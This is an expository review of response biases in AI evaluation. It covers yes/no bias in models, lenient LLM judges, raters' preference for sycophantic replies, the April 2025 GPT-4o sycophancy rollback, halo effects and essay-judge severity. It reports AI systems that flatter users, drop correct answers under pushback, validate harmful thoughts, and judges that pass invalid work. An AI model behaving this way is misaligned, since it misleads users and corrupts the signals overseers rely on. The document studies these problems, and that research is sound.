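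Four of the five models said "yes" more often than "no" across the two opposite wordings, which looks more like acquiescence than a preference for "no". However, all five endorsed the first option less often in both yes/no versions than in the neutral one. The neutral version may not be a sound baseline, because the option that later became "yes" always came first, and a position bias would inflate its share. Braun's data show that the form of a question strongly affects models' answers, but not which feature of the form is responsible.

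### Word, position and verdict

A "yes" combines a word, a place in the list of answers and a verdict that affirms what the question proposes. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, set out to separate these features. Huang put 20 moral dilemmas to ten recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, some at several levels of reasoning effort, and collected 1.35 million answers.

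Huang asked models both whether they approved of a course of action and whether they opposed it, sometimes printing "yes" first and sometimes "no". Varying the order identifies any preference for a printed position, but it can't separate a preference for the word "yes" from a preference for the affirmative verdict, because the two always go together in a yes/no question. To separate these two preferences, Huang replaced the words with neutral labels such as A and B, and varied the question, the meaning of each label and the printed order independently. Huang calls any remaining preference for affirming the question "verdict attachment". Each preference has a value from −1 to 1, where 0 means no preference.

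Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning switched off, had the largest overall yes-no bias, at −0.91. Of this, −0.70 was a pull towards the word "no" and −0.21 a pull towards the last option. Its verdict attachment was 0.04, which could be chance. The bias seemed to come from the wording and order of the options rather than from a general tendency to reject what the question proposed.

GPT-5.6-Luna, at its lowest reasoning setting, showed almost the opposite. Its overall bias was only −0.08, so it would have passed a test that only reversed the question, but its verdict attachment was 0.42, the largest in the study. Both results could occur if, when the answers were "yes" and "no", a tendency to affirm the question roughly cancelled out a tendency to choose the word "no". The model may also simply treat labelled answers differently. With more reasoning, its verdict attachment fell to 0.22 while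 its overall bias hardly changed, so the reversal test would also have missed the improvement.

Verdict attachment is the closest of the three to acquiescence, because it is a preference for affirming the proposition itself. By that standard, some recent models show something like the human bias, though others don't. The Nigerian experiment did not separate the components either, because "agree" was always both the word for the affirmative verdict and the first option. Huang's main comparisons use only 18 dilemmas, none of which asked a model to find mistakes in another model's work.

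### Judges that pass bad feedback

Developers often use a model judge for that task. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, tested 14 models as judges of feedback that the same models had written on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. Human experts checked the feedback from six of the models and marked each comment valid or invalid. A comment was invalid if it made an incorrect suggestion or referred to code that wasn't in the student's program. Each judge saw the assignment, the student's code, a corrected version, the test results and the feedback, and had to explain its reasoning before giving a verdict.

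Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments (the true positive rate, or TPR) but typically rejected less than 25% of the invalid ones (the true negative rate, or TNR). Jain and colleagues call this combination agreeableness bias. More than a quarter of the invalid comments were accepted by all 14 judges.

A judge like this can still have high accuracy, because only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid. With a TPR of 96% and a TNR of 25%, it would be right about 90.7% of the time. A judge that accepted every comment would be right 92.5% of the time.

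Agreeableness bias, despite its name, is leniency towards an output rather than acquiescence. Survey respondents report opinions, and researchers detect acquiescence when opposite wordings produce incompatible answers. Jain and colleagues used only one wording and compared the judges' verdicts with those of experts, so their result shows only leniency. A judge can be lenient without any inclination to agree, since it may have missed the mistake and accepted the comment as valid because it saw no fault. Sycophancy differs from both because it involves flattering users or agreeing with their views.

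Asking the reverse question would help separate the explanations. A judge that missed the mistake should answer "yes" when asked whether the comment is valid and "no" when asked whether it is invalid, while an acquiescent judge would tend to answer "yes" to both. Jain and colleagues did not run this test. They may also have encouraged acceptance by attributing the feedback to a teaching assistant and giving an example of a valid comment in the prompt, although they did warn the judge that the feedback might be invalid.

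Leniency may depend on the task. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had 13 model judges mark trivia answers and also reported a tendency towards leniency. But the judges that agreed best with people rejected correct answers more often than they accepted wrong ones. Checking a short answer against a known solution is easier than spotting a subtle error in advice about a program, which may explain some of the difference.

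### How leniency hides differences in quality

The effect on a system's reported quality follows from a short calculation. Let g be the share of the system's outputs that are truly valid. The judge passes some outputs correctly, and these make up g × TPR of the total. It also passes some invalid outputs. Invalid outputs make up 1 − g of the total, and the judge fails to reject a fraction 1 − TNR of them. Adding the two groups gives the apparent pass rate:

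Apparent pass rate = g × TPR + (1 − g)(1 − TNR)

A judge with a TPR of 0.96 and a TNR of 0.25 accepts 96% of valid outputs and 75% of invalid ones. If 92.5% of a system's outputs are valid, the judge accepts 0.888 + 0.056, or 94.4%, of them. If only half are valid, it accepts 0.48 + 0.375, or 85.5%. The two systems differ by 42.5 points in true validity but by only about 9 in the judge's results.

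Rearranging the formula shows why:

Apparent pass rate = (1 − TNR) + g × (TPR + TNR − 1)

With these values, the apparent rate is 0.75 + 0.21g. Even a system that is always wrong would pass 75% of the time, and each one-point gain in the true rate raises the apparent rate by only 0.21 points. The six systems that the experts checked had true rates between 86.5% and 95.4%. Their apparent rates under this judge would range only from 93.2% for the worst to 95.0% for the best.

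Choosing a judge by how often it accepts good work would therefore be a mistake. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest TPR in the study, at 83.8%, but also the highest TNR, at 53.5%. Its multiplier is 0.373 instead of 0.21, so it would preserve nearly 16 points of the 42.5-point gap. It would also reject about one valid comment in six, which matters if the judge decides what students see.

Leniency weakens training in the same way. If developers reward every output that the judge passes, valid outputs receive the reward 96% of the time and invalid ones 75% of the time. The model still gets more reward on average for valid outputs, but the difference is much smaller than it would be with an accurate judge.

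### Balanced wording, vetoes and calibration

Developers can balance a judge's questions as survey designers do, by asking both whether an output is valid and whether it is invalid, and by varying the order of the answers. Averaging the results reduces the effect of a preference for one word or position. As the Luna result shows, though, a small difference between the two wordings does not prove that the judge has no such preference. Huang instead lets the judge state its decision in its own words and has a second model classify it. Two families of classifying models agreed on 99.3% of the responses they both scored. Neither method will catch a mistake that the judge has overlooked, because the judge will give the same wrong verdict in every format.

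Using several judges helps only if some of them notice the mistake. When Jain and colleagues required eight of the 14 judges to call a comment valid, the estimated pass rate for one of the six systems was still off by 14.8 percentage points. Much of that error came from missing verdicts. In 9.7% of cases, a judge's output lacked a usable label or did not match the comment it was assessing, so it could not count towards the eight. After repairs cut missing verdicts to 3.5%, the largest error fell to 4.8 points.

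A minority veto rejects a comment if at least four of the 14 judges call it invalid. Missing verdicts do less harm here because they count as no objection. The veto reduced the largest error to 2.8 points after the repairs, but it still rejected only 30.9% of the invalid comments.

The error was small partly because two kinds of mistake offset each other. The veto also rejected 4.5% of valid comments, and when most comments are valid, those rejections nearly balance the invalid comments that slip through. The formula gives an apparent rate of 93.5% for a system with a true rate of 92.5%, but 82.3% for a system with a true rate of 50%. A veto tuned on good systems can therefore estimate their quality well but greatly overestimate the quality of a poor one. The method also still relies on human checking, because the threshold of four votes depended on human labels.

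Jain and colleagues' other remedy uses the human labels to measure the judges' leniency and correct for it. Their regression starts with 196 apparent pass rates, one for each combination of 14 systems and 14 judges. It estimates each system's true pass rate and each judge's TPR and TNR by finding the values that best reproduce those figures while staying close to the results of the human checks. With no human-checked systems, the largest error averaged 15.8 points, worse than the vote. With one checked system, the method matched the best vote, and with five, the error fell to 1.2 points. However, calibrating on five systems left only one for each test, and the largest error over one system will usually be smaller than the largest over several.

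The correction is more sensitive to errors in a judge's estimated TPR and TNR when the judge is very lenient. In the earlier example, where a true rate of 50% appeared as 85.5%, a developer who knew the judge's exact TPR and TNR could recover the 50%, but one who believed the TNR was 30% instead of 25% would get 59.6%. The regression also assumes that each judge is equally lenient towards every system, but a weak system may make cruder mistakes that are easier to catch.

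None of the human-checked systems had a true rate below 86.5%, so the study doesn't show how well the regression would work on a poor one. It also covers only one domain, feedback on beginners' code, where experts can usually establish whether a comment is right. Jain and colleagues left open whether their corrections would work on more subjective tasks, where human checkers may disagree.

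## Raters who prefer answers that agree with them

Acquiescence occurs when a respondent agrees with the question, while sycophancy occurs when an AI system's response agrees with the rater or flatters them, which may lead the rater to score it higher. Researchers can detect acquiescence by reversing the wording of a question, but this would not show whether raters favor sycophantic responses. To test that, they have to vary the response and see whether people rate it higher when it agrees with them.

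Raters may score a response higher because they enjoy being agreed with, or because they hold a mistaken belief and sincerely judge the response that repeats it to be more accurate. For example, someone who thinks goldfish forget everything within three seconds may mark down a correct answer because they believe it is wrong. Fact-checking could help that rater, but it would do little to change the ratings of someone who likes being told they are right.

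### Courtesy, self-image and granted requests

Courtesy bias leads some clinic patients to overstate their satisfaction out of politeness. It is a poor counterpart to raters' preference for agreement, because the rater flatters the provider instead of being flattered. Like general generosity, it also largely cancels out in a paired comparison.

Social desirability bias is people's tendency to give answers that make them look good, such as overstating how often they exercise. Like sycophancy, it involves the respondent's self-image, but respondents flatter themselves instead of being flattered by the model. It might work against sycophancy if a labeller picks the more critical reply to seem discerning.

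A closer counterpart is the higher rating a provider may get for granting a request. A patient with a cold who asks for antibiotics and gets them may leave happier than one whose doctor explains that they won't work. If the clinic rewards doctors for high ratings, it also rewards needless prescriptions. A student's rating of a teacher who marks generously is closer still, because the mark is an assessment of the student's own work. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people judged algorithms fairer and more trustworthy after receiving favourable outcomes. These cases share an incentive with sycophancy, though that doesn't prove they share a psychological cause.

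### What preference labels rewarded in 2023

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) provide the best-known early evidence in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They showed that five AI assistants of the time often gave way to users. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. They then looked for a possible source of this behavior in the preference labels.

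Sharma and colleagues sampled 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a preference dataset that Anthropic had published. GPT-4 compared the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. Each comparison became a number x, which was 1 if response A had more of the feature, −1 if B did and 0 if they were equal. A regression then estimated a weight w for each feature:

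P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₃x₂₃))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the gap between the two scores split into 23 parts. It correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices held back for testing, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data did.

No single feature changed the probability that raters preferred a response by more than about six percentage points, for example from 50% to 56%. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Raters also tended to prefer truthful responses. They therefore modestly favored agreement, but the analysis could not separate agreement with users who were right from agreement with users who were wrong.

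In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. They compared a sycophantic reply, which convincingly agreed with the user, with two corrections, one with an explanation and one without. Claude 2's reward model scored the sycophantic reply above the unexplained correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic reply higher 45% of the time.

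Each sycophantic reply was the one that another reward model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts, so the experiment tested preferences using very persuasive falsehoods, not typical ones.

Sharma and colleagues also had five crowd workers compare each sycophantic reply with a correction that included an explanation. The workers could not look anything up. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. Because the workers had not stated the misconceptions themselves, their mistakes show that outsiders can fail to recognise a well-written falsehood, but provide little evidence about whether people enjoy hearing their own views confirmed.

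The reward model often chose a sycophantic reply when a truthful one was available. For the hardest misconceptions, Sharma and colleagues generated 4,096 replies from a model instructed to be sycophantic and used the reward model to select one. The selected reply was sycophantic about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for a selector that always preferred truthful replies. The reward model did better when the researchers added a request for truthful answers to the conversation it was scoring.

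### When agreement is deserved

Agreement is often correct. A user who says the Earth orbits the Sun should hear "yes", and someone describing a bereavement may need acknowledgement more than advice. A preference for agreement is not a response bias if raters favour it only where it is deserved. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes ChatGPT users who welcomed its validation, including one whose mental health seemed to benefit. About 9% of the discussions in the study included serious concerns, for example that ChatGPT would endorse harmful thoughts.

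Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested this by sorting conversations according to whether the user's claim was valid. They examined HH-RLHF, votes from Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, a dataset with raters in five countries. A model judge classified each claim and scored each response from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). Its output matched human labels on 92% and 93% of items in two checks.

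The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable response, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one. The last two columns show the gap for two kinds of claim.

| Dataset | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap, all claims | Gap, valid factual claims | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
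| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often largest where agreement is appropriate. HH-RLHF fits that description, since its gap is much larger for valid factual claims than for invalid moral ones. Chatbot Arena fits less well, since its largest gap among the listed categories is for invalid moral or interpersonal claims, where a good response should push back. That figure may be imprecise, because a category needed only slightly more than 100 comparisons to be included.

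Whether this preference is weak also depends on how one treats ties. When the two responses differed in agreeableness, raters chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. A preference of that size could affect a reward model, but these percentages don't measure how much training would enlarge it.

The raters' roles may explain part of the difference between datasets. Chatbot Arena voters judge replies to their own questions, whereas the HH-RLHF crowd workers were playing a user. A voter who has just described a quarrel with a friend has more at stake in whether the reply takes their side. But the datasets also contain different questions and responses, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the role.

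### Pairs that differ only in flattery

In ordinary preference data, the responses in a pair differ in many ways. The more agreeable response may also be clearer or more accurate, so a rater could choose it without caring about agreement. Researchers can address this with controlled pairs, in which the responses differ in flattery but are otherwise as similar as possible.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) uses 100 questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" A language model answered each question and then rewrote its answer to be more sycophantic. Rewriting can accidentally change other things, such as the quality of the prose, so the model then rewrote the sycophantic answer into a new plain one. Comparing these two rewrites is fairer than comparing a rewrite with an original. If both contain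 the same facts, a consistent preference for one must come from the flattery or a remaining difference in style.

Model judges chose the sycophantic version in about 75–85% of these pairs, while people chose it in about 50%. The human result does not show that people are indifferent to flattery, because the raters were judging replies to someone else's opinions.

Controlled pairs also cannot hold accuracy fixed for every kind of agreement. A model can add "what an insightful question" to an answer without changing its facts, but an answer that endorses a false claim is less accurate than one that corrects it. For false claims, researchers have to measure how much accuracy people will give up for agreement, as the misconception experiment tried to do.

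For disputed opinions, researchers could show the same two replies to people on opposite sides. Suppose one reply argues for a four-day working week and the other argues against it. If 60% of supporters and 40% of opponents choose the reply in favour, the 20-point difference comes from the raters' own views, since both groups read the same texts. Some raters may still sincerely find the arguments on their own side more convincing. Asking raters separately how accurate and how enjoyable they found each reply would help to distinguish them from raters who just like being agreed with, provided that one answer does not influence the other.

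### How people rate systems that validate them

In recent experiments, people judged replies about their own lives and opinions. The results depend heavily on what the researchers compared the sycophantic system with.

In a live experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with one of two versions of GPT-4o. One was instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable (the instructions appear in an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). People rated the approving version's responses 0.46 points higher for quality on a seven-point scale. In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a written dilemma and read a single reply. The approving replies scored 0.64 and 0.90 points higher, even though other people had judged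 the person in the dilemma to be in the wrong.

A warm, human-like tone had no significant effect on quality ratings in the experiment that varied it, so friendliness alone does not explain the preference for agreement. But the comparison system was at the opposite extreme, so people may have been marking condemnation down as much as they were marking approval up. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral condition, partly because readers often took "neutral" replies as approval.

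In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared a sycophantic system with a neutral one that offered several perspectives without taking the user's side. Both had the same instructions on tone. After discussing a personal situation with one of the two, 391 people rated the support they had received. The sycophantic system scored 0.54 standard deviations higher for emotional support and 0.73 higher for esteem support (validation and recognition of strengths). The systems did not differ significantly in informational support, such as practical advice.

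In another of their experiments, 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging system, unlabelled and in random order, then chose one to continue with. Just over half (54.6%) chose the sycophantic system, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. These people were more likely to say that the system they chose understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging system more often cited objective advice. This is better evidence than the misconception experiment that people enjoy agreement, because the raters were discussing their own situations.

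Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, randomly assigned 200 people to discuss three policy topics with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The ordinary version had no special instructions, one put accuracy before agreement, and two were sycophantic to different degrees. On five-point scales, participants rated the accuracy-first version 0.78 points lower than the ordinary one for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the ordinary one.

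In separate tests, the ordinary version already matched users' stated views 72% to 80% of the time, where 50% would be neutral, so making it more sycophantic may have added little that people valued. Naveed and Fain also found that when a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer, the strongly sycophantic version ended up with the right one 8.7% of the time, compared with 81.9% for the accuracy-first version. Their participants never saw those tests, so the ratings do not show that people would knowingly accept such errors. The ratings also do not show whether people disliked the disagreement itself or the way the accuracy-first version expressed it, because the instructions changed both.

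Raters may not notice that agreement has influenced them. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports experiments in which people saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. Warning labellers about flattery may therefore have little effect, since a reply that agrees with them can seem fair.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI encountered the problem in ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people used. On 24 April 2025 it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and it finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April it had judged the model's behaviour unacceptable, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described the withdrawn model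 as "overly flattering or agreeable". Its longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), added that the model had validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, which raised concerns about mental health and risky behaviour.

The update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which training combined with several other signals. OpenAI believed that the update's changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It said that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable responses.

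Adding a new signal could change which reply scores higher overall. Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply one point above a flattering one, and a new thumbs signal scores the flattering reply two points above the honest one. If the thumbs signal has 20% of the weight, the honest reply leads by 0.8 − 0.4, or 0.4 points. At 40%, it trails by 0.2 points, even though both signals still give the replies the same scores as before.

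OpenAI's checks before the launch gave conflicting evidence. The model generally did well in offline evaluations, which use prepared tasks without live users. A small group of users tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions in ordinary use, and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but they did not explicitly identify sycophancy. OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy. The company launched the model because of the positive user results and later called that decision "the wrong call".

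The accounts do not establish that the thumbs signal caused the change. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said that changes to user feedback, memory and fresher data may each have contributed. It did not publish a comparison of versions trained with and without the signal, or say how much weight the signal had. It is also unclear how new the practice was, because the shorter account describes thumbs data as a normal part of shaping OpenAI's models, while the longer one calls the signal an addition. The A/B results do not show that users liked the flattery in particular, since the update changed other things too. Thumbs data also comes only from users who choose to press the buttons.

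OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user ratings are good. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest intervening earlier, by checking preference data for claims that should be corrected and reweighting the data so that raters' choices on those claims do not reward agreement.

OpenAI also planned to give long-term user satisfaction much more weight than immediate reactions, but that may not be enough. Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 people for three weeks, some of whom discussed personal topics with a sycophantic system every other day. Those people consistently found the conversations more helpful than people with the neutral system did, and felt increasingly understood as the weeks passed. By the end, they were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 compared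 with 5.70 on a seven-point scale). A developer who asked them only about the AI system would have missed that difference.

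## Halo effects across separate ratings

Users who like a response because it agrees with them may also rate it as clearer or more accurate. This would be a halo effect, in which an overall impression or one conspicuous trait changes the ratings of other traits. It can affect any questionnaire that asks about several qualities, because answers that look like separate measurements may partly repeat a single opinion. AI developers face the same problem when they collect separate scores for accuracy, relevance and style.

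### Officers and instructors

The American psychologist Thorndike (1920) examined the ratings that army officers received from their superiors. The superiors had to rate each officer's physical qualities, intelligence, leadership and character separately, with strict instructions to judge each one independently. Even so, officers who were rated highly on one quality tended to be rated highly on the others. Thorndike concluded that the superiors thought of each man as generally good or generally inferior, and that this feeling influenced how they judged his specific qualities.

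The later handbook *Procedures in employment psychology* gives some of his figures as correlations, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. In one judge's ratings of 137 aviation cadets, intelligence correlated at 0.51 with physique, 0.58 with leadership and 0.64 with character. Ratings of general ability as an officer correlated at 0.67 on average with ratings of flying, a highly specialised skill.

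Such correlations do not prove that one judgement influenced another. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) point out in *The Halo Effect* that people with pleasant personalities may really be better looking on average, so they ran an experiment that changed the overall impression while keeping the other traits the same.

In one experiment, 118 students each watched one of two filmed interviews with a Belgian college instructor who spoke English with a noticeable accent. He was warm and respectful towards students in one interview, and cold and distrustful in the other. On an eight-point scale of liking, he averaged 5.48 in the warm version and 3.18 in the cold one. Most students who saw the warm version found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. Opinions of his accent were evenly split after the warm interview but overwhelmingly negative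 after the cold one.

The instructor might have smiled more when he was acting warm. Nisbett and Wilson checked this by showing the films without sound to 34 students, who rated his appearance and mannerisms almost the same in both. They couldn't check his accent this way, so the finding about his accent depends on the assumption that he spoke the same way in both films.

Most students denied that their liking for the instructor had affected their other ratings. Those who had seen the cold version tended to say the reverse, that his appearance, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less. If people are unaware of a halo effect, telling them to rate each trait independently is unlikely to remove it, which fits what happened with the army form.

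A description can have a similar effect on student ratings. In *When You're Hot, You're Hot!*, researchers told some students that a lecturer was warm and others that he was cold. Students who expected warmth rated him as a more effective teacher and as more sociable and humorous. It made no difference whether the researchers introduced him as a professor of physical education or of social psychology.

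### Separating halo from real quality

Good work is often good in several respects. Someone who writes clear sentences may also construct clear arguments, and an accurate rater would score both highly. *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error* (1993), a critical review, concluded that researchers had not managed to separate this true halo from illusory halo, which comes from the rater. It proposed a moratorium on using halo measures as outcomes in applied research.

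One attempt to separate them uses residual correlations. A statistical model estimates the overall quality of each essay, the severity of each rater and the difficulty of each trait, and uses these to predict every score. The residual is the actual score minus the prediction. Researchers then check whether a rater's residuals on one trait correlate with their residuals on another.

Suppose the model predicts 120 points out of 200 for both grammar and argument on two essays. A rater likes one essay and gives it 140 for both traits, but dislikes the other and gives it 100 for both. The residuals (actual minus predicted scores) are +20 for both traits on the first essay and −20 for both on the second, so the grammar and argument residuals are perfectly correlated. For a rater without a halo effect, an unexpectedly high grammar score would not help predict the argument score.

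The same pattern can also arise without a halo effect. A rater who sincerely disagrees with the others about an essay's overall quality will score it above or below the prediction on every trait. If spelling and grammar really are more closely linked than the other traits, their residuals will correlate no matter how carefully people rate them. An experiment like Nisbett and Wilson's is more convincing because it controls what creates the impression.

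### Confident wording and missed errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo looked for similar effects in crowd workers who rated AI text. One group marked whether each response contained any of ten kinds of error, including factual errors, repetition and irrelevance. A different group rated overall quality from 1 to 5.

Some of the responses came from the same model but answered a different prompt. The workers should have marked these as irrelevant. The instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request, so they had no reason to find more factual errors in these responses, but they did. Hosking and colleagues suspect that a poor first impression affected the workers' other judgements. Some workers may also have taken "factually incorrect" to mean a wrong answer to the question on the screen.

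In another experiment, Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to tell models to answer in either an authoritative or a cautious tone. Because these instructions could also change how many errors the models made, the researchers checked a sample of responses themselves. Crowd workers missed factual errors in general, and missed more when the wording was assertive. They reported more factual errors in cautious responses than in ordinary ones, even though the researchers had found fewer there.

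The researchers acknowledge that their own checks were not strictly unbiased. The cautious instruction also raised the models' refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, so the main results exclude refusals. Even so, the crowd workers' judgements of factual accuracy moved in the opposite direction from the researchers', which is hard to explain by a change in the models' real error rate.

Satisficing may contribute to halo effects, because noticing a confident tone takes less effort than checking a fact. Workers agreed less about factual errors (0.64) than about refusals (0.94), on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. Raters may also use formatting as a shortcut, since a neat layout can make a response look more carefully researched than it is.

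Assertiveness also correlated at 0.68 with overall quality ratings. Assertiveness may have raised workers' ratings, or better responses may have seemed more assertive. If assertiveness itself raises ratings, a reward model could learn to reward it. Llama 2, which Meta trained on a large amount of human preference data, was more assertive than other models with similar quality ratings. Hosking and colleagues treat this as preliminary evidence because the models also differed in other ways.

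### What users expect from a model

A rater can also form an impression before reading any responses. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave each of 162 people one of six models from the GPT and Claude families. An introductory page described the model either accurately or as a stronger or weaker member of its family, so some people using GPT-3.5 thought they had GPT-5. Each person then worked with the model to recreate an image, write a message applying for a sales job and invent funny acronyms.

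Before using the models, people with an oversold model rated it 4.21 out of 5 on average for usefulness and ease of use, compared with 3.96 among people with an undersold one. For perceived intelligence, the averages were 5.46 and 4.79 out of 7. Using the models narrowed these gaps but did not close them. The strongest models could not be oversold and the weakest could not be undersold, so people with oversold models had weaker ones on average. Real differences in capability therefore cannot explain why their impressions stayed higher.

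The descriptions had no significant effect on the quality of the finished work, but people did better work with more capable models. How well the model had met people's expectations predicted how their opinion of it changed, while the quality of their work did not. A difference of one standard deviation on this expectations measure was associated with a change of about half a standard deviation in opinion.

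Part of this contrast may come from how Morabito and colleagues measured quality. GPT-5 graded the work, and its grades correlated at only 0.30 with those of human raters, who agreed about as weakly with one another. A measure this noisy could fail to predict people's opinions even if the work's actual quality influenced them. Asking people whether a model met their expectations is also close to asking whether their opinion of it improved.

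Morabito and colleagues argue that preference data, including the data behind public leaderboards, reflects users' expectations at least as much as the models. Their experiment supports this better for ratings where users know which model they are using, such as thumbs-up ratings in ChatGPT, than for Chatbot Arena, where voters compare anonymous replies. A model's reputation can affect those votes only if voters recognise its style or otherwise guess its identity. For evaluations that rely on users' judgements, Morabito and colleagues recommend hiding the model's identity or measuring users' expectations too.

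### Several scores in one output

Developers can save money by asking a model judge for all its trait scores at once. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) had GPT-4 score news summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance in a single output. Coherence is how well the sentences fit together, and consistency is whether the facts match the original article. GPT-4's scores for these two traits had a correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human experts. Its consistency scores therefore added almost nothing to its coherence scores, even though a summary can read well and still misreport the article.

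GPT-4 gave the coherence score first, so that score was already in its context when it generated the consistency score. Stureborg and colleagues call the first score's influence on the second an anchoring effect, after people's tendency to stay close to a number they have just seen.

The contrast with the experts probably exaggerates the halo effect. The experts rated most summaries 4 or 5 out of 5 for consistency, and scores that vary so little tend to correlate weakly with other scores. In a related test with the older GPT-3.5, scoring coherence last instead of first lowered the coherence score's rank correlation with expert ratings only from 0.400 to 0.368. The study used a June 2023 version of GPT-4, so 0.979 may not be typical of current judges.

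### An audit of 12 essay judges

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) tested newer models and compared scores produced together with scores produced separately. The paper is a single-author preprint that had not yet passed peer review. Sunkavalli pre-registered the main hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data, although only the author's own records show the timing.

In the audit, 12 models from four developers scored 2,377 essays. Of these, 977 were Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam. The other 1,400 were English essays from ASAP, a public collection in which two trained people had scored every essay. Each model scored every essay three times, except Claude Sonnet 4, which became unavailable partway through the study and scored only the Brazilian essays.

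The judges differed greatly in severity, which is a rater's overall tendency to score low or high. On the Brazilian exam's 1,000-point scale, Llama 3.3 averaged 30 points above the human scores and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 points below them. Yet every judge's correlation with the human scores was between 0.47 and 0.56. Subtracting 150 points from every score a judge gives would not change its correlation, so developers who choose a judge by correlation alone will not notice its severity.

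The judges' average scores on the English essays spanned 15% to 33% of the scale, depending on the set of essays, while the two trained people differed by about 1%. Scores from 11 judges will usually span a wider range than scores from two people, but on a measure that allows for this, the judges' severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much. Rewording the instructions hardly changed the judges' order of strictness in Portuguese but changed it considerably in English.

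Severity mostly cancels out in paired comparisons, but it matters when a score has to reach a threshold. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays passed on their human scores but failed when Amazon's Nova Lite was the judge. Sunkavalli used 100 human-scored essays to correct Nova Lite's average. This reduced the wrongful fails to 10% of essays, but another 16% now passed despite having failing human scores. Scoring each essay repeatedly made the results more stable but didn't remove the severity.

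A judge's severity can also change when its developer releases a new version. All five version changes in the audit shifted scores by more than chance would explain. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the average score by 133 points, while moving from Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite raised it by 125. A school that switched to Sonnet 4.6 between terms could mistake the lower scores for a decline in its students' writing.

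Agreement with human scores changed in four of the five cases, although Sunkavalli had predicted that it would stay the same and that these shifts would therefore go unnoticed. Rescoring the same 20 essays with the old and new versions was enough to detect four of the shifts reliably. Detecting the smallest, a drop of 19 points, took about 100 essays. All the models ran on one hosting service, so changes to the service may have contributed to the shifts.

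### Halo in the audit

Sunkavalli's pre-registered halo test compared the judges' residual correlations on the Brazilian essays with those of trained people on two sets of English essays. The judges averaged 0.264 and the people 0.148, which suggested that judges might have more halo than trained people. But the human average combined 0.00 to 0.07 on one set with 0.26 on the other, and the essays, languages and traits differed between the two groups.

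For a fairer comparison, Sunkavalli had 11 judges score the same traits on the same English essays as the people and calculated all the residuals together, which reversed the result.

| English essays | Judges, lowest to highest | Judges, median | Two trained people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

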